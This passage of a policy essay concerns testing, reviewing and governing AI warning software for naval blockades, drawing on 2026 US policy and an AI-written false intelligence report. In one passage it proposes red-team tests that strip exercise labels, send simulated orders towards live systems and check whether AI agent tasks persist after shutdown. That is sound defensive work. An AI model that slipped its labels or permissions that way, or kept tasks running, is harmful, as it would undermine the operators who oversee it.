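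Even if the software catches all five blockades in such a test, its true detection rate could be as low as 55 per cent, since software with that rate would catch all five about one time in 20. To rule out a detection rate below 95 per cent by the same standard, the software would have to catch 59 in a row, and nobody has 59 comparable blockades to test it on. False alarms are easier to measure because quiet days are plentiful. A run of 3,000 ordinary days without a false alert, a little over eight years, would support a claim that false alerts occur on no more than 0.1 per cent of such days. That support would be somewhat weaker if neighbouring days resemble each other.

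A buyer can therefore expect decent evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about misses. A supplier can always lower the false-alarm rate by raising the alert threshold, and tests may never reveal the extra misses. Testing with invented attacks would help. Naval planners could design a blockade to evade the software, and testers could insert simulated data from it into records of real quiet weeks. The result would depend on how inventive the planners were, but it would at least test the system against deliberate evasion.

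Tests of warning software should include the people who use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulated attacks on both the software and its users. The proposal concerns nuclear command systems, but duty officers in any warning system can be tired at the end of a night shift.

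Testing also has to continue after purchase, since the model inside may change several times a year. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office can do little checking, because only three of the ten posts authorised in 2023 were filled as of February 2026.

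Error rates alone reveal little if the agency keeps the indicators and their weights secret, though agencies will object that publishing the rates would help a rival stay below the threshold. Hart and Goldwater published counts of American missile alarms in 1980, during the Cold War. An agency that still considers publication too risky could give the figures to auditors and legislators with security clearances.

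Ministers would also benefit from calibrated probabilities, meaning that events the software gives a 10 per cent chance should happen about one time in ten. Blockades are too rare to check this directly, so testers would have to use more common events, such as whether an exercise ends on time or a cutter enters restricted waters. Good calibration on these events would not guarantee good calibration on blockades. It also would not prove that the software is useful, since always giving the base rate is perfectly calibrated too.

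### Tracing sources and keeping labels attached

Source tracing mainly reduces false alarms. If every report carries a code for the original observation, the software can recognise the fisherman's sighting in five different reports and count it once. Intelligence agencies often hide their sources even from each other, but the code can show that two reports share a source without identifying it. If a clerk mistakenly gives two independent witnesses the same code, however, the software will count their sightings as one, which weakens the evidence for a real attack.

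Readers also need to know where AI contributed to an assessment. Shanahan argued in 2025 that American leaders should require assessments that support nuclear planning to disclose explicitly any use of generative AI. The Pentagon has since adopted a similar rule for software. Guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified input, requires a person to approve AI changes to safety-critical functions, and requires developers to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

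That guidance does not cover intelligence reports. An equivalent rule might have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship much earlier, because the identification of the cargo would have been labeled as a chatbot's unverified claim. But a general "AI-assisted" label would soon lose its value, because it could end up on nearly everything. The Pentagon's own platform for generative AI had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. It would be more useful to mark the specific claim that came from the model and attach the supporting document, in this case the manifest.

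Exercise labels need similar protection now that armed forces use AI to write their exercises. NATO staff used an AI-enabled system to develop exercise material in September 2026, and about 8,000 people took part in the alliance's STEADFAST DUEL exercise that autumn. NATO reported no leak of fictional events into live systems. Eurasia Review proposes that labels stay attached through every summary, export, database search and transfer between countries, and that training software have only limited, temporary permissions.

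It also proposes testing this by having exercise directors deliberately remove a label, replay an old briefing and send a simulated order towards a protected live system. They would then measure what the system blocked, what reached a person, and whether later tasks kept running after the first AI agent had stopped. This is only a proposal so far, but the faulty test data of 1979 is good evidence that such tests are needed. The fictional enemy can still be as convincing as anyone likes, provided that its reports cannot authorise anything outside the exercise. That is the reply to some planners' worry that such controls would make exercises slow and artificial.

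Exercise labels can also cause a miss, because if a real attack begins during an exercise, someone may file the first reports of it as simulated. Directors should therefore also insert a genuine event into the exercise and measure how long the staff take to recognise it.

### Checking an alert

A government could bar visible military moves in response to an alert until someone has found at least one sign of the rival's purpose that the software did not use. If a reviewer learns that the fleet's supply ships carry two months of fuel, and this is ten times as likely before a blockade as before an exercise, the chance that an alert at the loose setting is true rises from 4.5 to about 32 per cent. But a careful rival may leave no such sign, so the rule should not delay meetings or quiet preparations.

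Reviewers could also record their own estimates before they see the machine's score. This should reduce automation bias, and comparing the two over time would show which tends to be more accurate. The evidence for this practice is limited. The West Point experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show that making an estimate first helped.

There is also a practical problem, because an analyst woken by an alert already knows that the score passed 70. The agency could avoid this by regularly sending analysts files without scores, some from alerts and some from weeks the software classified as normal. This would take many hours, most of them spent on quiet weeks, but it is one of the few review procedures that could catch coercion the software missed.

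After an alert, officials tend to discuss the threat, and a junior official may be reluctant to raise a benign explanation such as the contaminated fish. Assigning a named person to argue for the benign explanation makes this less awkward. That person should have to say what evidence would disprove it, such as a fleet that stays after the tenth day. When the score is low, someone should argue for the hostile explanation instead.

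After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel set up a small unit in military intelligence whose officers argue against the prevailing view. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised the country again. This failure suggests that listeners can get used to a professional dissenter and discount his arguments, though it does not show that the unit was useless, because nobody counts the errors it prevented.

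An alert that nobody confirms should eventually expire, along with the precautions that depend on it. Otherwise patrol boats sent out for a week may stay for a year. The expiry date should suit the threat. For the island's alert, a day or two after the exercise is due to end would be much better than the third day, which would be too soon.

Some danger can remain after an alert expires. Suppose that evidence seeming to confirm an alert would turn up within the set time in 80 per cent of real blockades and 10 per cent of false alerts. If none turns up, the chance of a blockade falls from 4.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. That is still ten times the base rate, and a patient rival may be waiting. The patrol boats can return to port, but an analyst should keep watching for signs of a blockade.

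### A ladder of responses

In an RSIS commentary, Phua suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if later information changes the assessment? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow future options before leaders are confident about what is happening?

The table applies them to the island. The last column shows how likely a blockade must be for each response to be worthwhile. These figures are invented but follow the cost rule, so they rise with the harm a response would do if the alert were false.

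| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Committing? | Narrowing? | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order new satellite images and call the fish dock | No | Yes | No | No | 0.5% |
| Ministers meet and officials check food and fuel stocks | Probably not | Yes | No | No | 1% |
| The navy asks the rival about the exercise | Yes | Mostly | No | No | 1% |
| Private talks with the ally | Perhaps | Yes | Slightly | Slightly | 3% |
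| Missile crews on call in their barracks | Perhaps | Yes | No | No | 5% |
| Patrol boats watch the fleet from a distance | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Slightly | 10% |
| Missile batteries move to the coast | Yes | Within days | Somewhat | Yes | 25% |
| The ally sends a destroyer | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| Ministers publicly promise to break any blockade | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 60% |

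An unreviewed alert at the loose setting has a 4.5 per cent chance of being true, which would justify every measure down to private talks with the ally. If a careful reviewer passes the alert, the chance rises to 30 per cent, which is enough to justify moving the missile batteries. Deploying the destroyer requires stronger evidence.

The answers to the four questions can conflict. A telephone call to the rival's navy is visible to the rival, yet it commits the government to almost nothing. Secrecy also carries a risk. If the rival finds out that missile crews are secretly on call, it may take this more seriously than an announced patrol, since governments preparing an attack usually try to hide their preparations.

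None of Phua's four questions covers what the response would achieve if the warning were right. Collecting new satellite images, for example, passes all four but would not stop any ships. A response may also need to be visible to work, because missiles cannot deter a rival that has not noticed them.

When a preparation takes days, ministers need a deadline for ordering it as well as an estimate of how likely the threat is. If the island's reserves take four days to assemble and the danger begins on the tenth day, ministers have to decide by the sixth, whatever evidence they have by then. Their choices in peacetime can make that deadline earlier or later. For example, storing equipment near the units that would use it lets the reserves assemble faster, so ministers can decide later.

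The ladder's main benefit is fewer unnecessary provocations. In the earlier example of a tense period, half of the false alerts that passed review led to a visible military move, and the expected number of escalations in 1,000 days was 0.625. If the ladder cut that share to a tenth, the expected number would fall to 0.125. But if it reduced responses to true alerts in the same proportion, the government would make a visible move against a real blockade in only a tenth of the cases that passed review. The ladder is worth having only if the evidence required for the higher rungs appears more often when the threat is real.

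The American missile-warning conferences are the best-documented ladder of this kind, and the needless takeoff of June 1980 is a reason to check that no step automatically triggers a higher one. Taiwan's published procedure has a related weakness, since a Chinese drill activates the response centre and the armed units together. This is understandable, because Chinese forces are so close that a separate decision about the armed units might come too late.

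### Asking the rival

Advance notice of an exercise helps even if the other side does not trust it. An announced end date gives analysts something to check, and a fleet that stays past it is much stronger evidence of a blockade. But notice can also serve as cover for an attack, as it did for Egypt in 1973, so a government should lower its estimate of the risk only a little when a rival announces an exercise.

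The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, and in 2008 their defence ministries set up a telephone link. In 2014 they signed memoranda on notice of major military activities and on safe behaviour when their ships meet, and they added rules for aircraft the following year. These arrangements are looser than the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned specific acts such as simulated attacks on each other's ships.

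China and the United States have also signed up to a regional code, adopted in 2014, for naval ships that meet unexpectedly. The code is voluntary. It does not apply to coastguards, which is a serious gap because a quarantine of Taiwan would rely on coastguard cutters.

Crisis communication channels between China and the United States have a mixed record. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan, senior Chinese officials did not take American calls for hours. In August 2022, China cancelled the maritime safety talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, on the day American forces shot down the Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. The military channels reopened after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping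 met in November 2023.

Calls have also worked. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told the Senate in 2021 that intelligence had led him to believe China feared an American attack. He had called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to say that none was coming. China's fear was a false alarm, and a call was probably the quickest way to correct it. In September 2024 China gave the United States some notice before it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific.

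So the channels seem to work when both governments want calm, and to fail when one wants to show anger. A refusal to answer through a channel that normally works is some evidence of bad intent. In February 2022, for example, Ukraine used a European agreement on military transparency to ask Russia about its build-up, and Russia gave no explanation. But China has refused calls so often without attacking anyone that American analysts would learn very little from one more refusal.

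Taiwan is worse off. Beijing suspended official contact with its government in 2016, so a duty officer there who wants to ask about a fleet has no official number to call.

### The rules that now apply

Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and consider alternatives, and Directive 206 requires them to cite sources in finished products. Both directives predate chatbots, and neither sets limits on error rates. The fixed vocabulary in Directive 203 can also mislead a minister. It defines a probability of 1 to 5 per cent as "almost no chance" and 5 to 20 per cent as "very unlikely", but under the cost rule a probability in either range may be enough to justify a response. Briefers should therefore give the number along with the words.

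Under the framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024, US agencies could not distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The framework was still in force in spring 2026, when the report about the Chinese ship went out. Either somebody broke the rule, or it did not apply because an analyst had also worked on the report, which meant the report was not based "solely" on AI output.

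President Trump then rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. Those deadlines passed on 3 September and 3 October. Neither document appears to be public, and there is also a classified annex, so an unpublished replacement for the labelling rule may exist.

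Observers disagree about what the new memorandum means. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a more cautious stance than the administration took in 2025. The text supports both readings, because Trump ordered agencies to make the newest models available "without delay" and also to ensure that AI is reliable and that commanders remain accountable. But he set no standard of accuracy that a warning system must meet and did not limit what an alert may trigger.

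The Pentagon's strategy, which defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026, clearly favours speed. It aims to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification, according to Ynetnews. The Decoder reports that the strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". A later Navy strategy takes the same view and measures success by the time between capturing new data and producing a military effect. That measure is reasonable for air defence, but in strategic warning it would reward reacting as quickly as possible to a false alert, unless the Navy also measured how quickly it finds and corrects mistakes.

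Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, hardly affects warning software. It requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and software that tells ministers a blockade may be coming does not use force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as part of a weapon, but even that definition would leave out a warning score. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and last updated it in 2023. Trump ordered an update by early September 2026, but no new version appears to have been published.

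NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy includes principles such as traceability, reliability and governability (the ability to control a system and intervene). These principles would support source tracing and exercise labels, but the strategy does not prescribe a test for either.

The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding, and Shanahan points out that it does not address the harder problem, which is that AI may shape the intelligence leaders see before they decide. The US Congress has a similar policy, which calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but a president could comply with both the policy and the statement while relying on a false report that a chatbot wrote.

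Plummer (2025), in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, proposes rules for gray-zone competition. He would allow AI for early warning with very few limits, because he considers it defensive and stabilising, but would audit predictions of an adversary's wartime decisions. A coercion alert is both an early warning and a prediction of what the rival will decide. Auditing seems the safer choice for these alerts, because a false one can lead to escalation.

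### Since the ship report

No rule made public between the CNN story of 18 September and early December 2026 appears to deal specifically with AI in intelligence reports. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes one source as saying, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." According to Gulf News, the three senators who asked for an investigation wanted strong professional standards to keep AI errors out of distributed intelligence, and they criticised the decision to revoke the Biden memorandum.

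The closest new rule is the Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, which covers the department's intelligence staff. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive requires human oversight when AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including on critical infrastructure. But the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement if he or she documents the reasons and stays within the law.

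International talks have not filled the gap. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the United States, Israel and Russia opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at a November conference in Geneva, which ended with two more years of discussion planned. Even a treaty on such weapons would probably not have covered warning software.

### Does review take too long?

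The best argument against these procedures is that they use up the time that warning is meant to provide. A rival could be in position by the time someone has traced the sources, argued for a benign explanation and waited for a second report.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the alert. Suppose an immediate response to a real blockade would prevent 100 units of harm, and the same response to a false alert would cause 10. A careful reviewer takes one day, passes 90 per cent of true alerts and rejects 90 per cent of false ones. The table gives the average loss per alert, to the nearest unit, for two cases, one in which a day's delay makes the response to a real blockade slightly less effective and one in which it makes the response much less effective.

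| | Weak alert (4.5% chance of being true) | Strong alert (38%) |
|---|---|---|
| Respond at once | 10 | 6 |
| Review first, if a day's delay costs 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Review first, if a day's delay costs 20 | 2 | 11 |

Spending a day reviewing a weak alert is clearly worthwhile, even when delay does serious harm. Reviewing a strong alert for a day makes no real difference if delay does little harm, and makes things worse if delay does serious harm. The objection is therefore right about some alerts, and a government that puts every alert through the same review will respond too slowly to the ones that matter most.

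Ministers can also order a partial response before an alert is confirmed. While an analyst checks the supply ships, officials can count food stocks and missile crews can stay near their barracks. The government then loses very little time if the alert turns out to be true.

Deadlines for reviewing alerts would also help. In September 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment by giving each hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a route to higher officials, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. His memo concerns purchases and permissions, but the same approach would suit alerts. For example, if the reviewer had not finished by noon, the alert would go to ministers marked "unreviewed", so that a slow review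 could not hold back a real warning.

Skipping an early check may not save time. With the Chinese ship, reading the manifest at the start would probably have been faster than preparing an operation and calling it off.

These safeguards do not work for an attack that arrives in minutes. Ministers have to decide beforehand which defensive steps commanders may take on their own, such as sending crews to shelter, and which still need approval by telephone.
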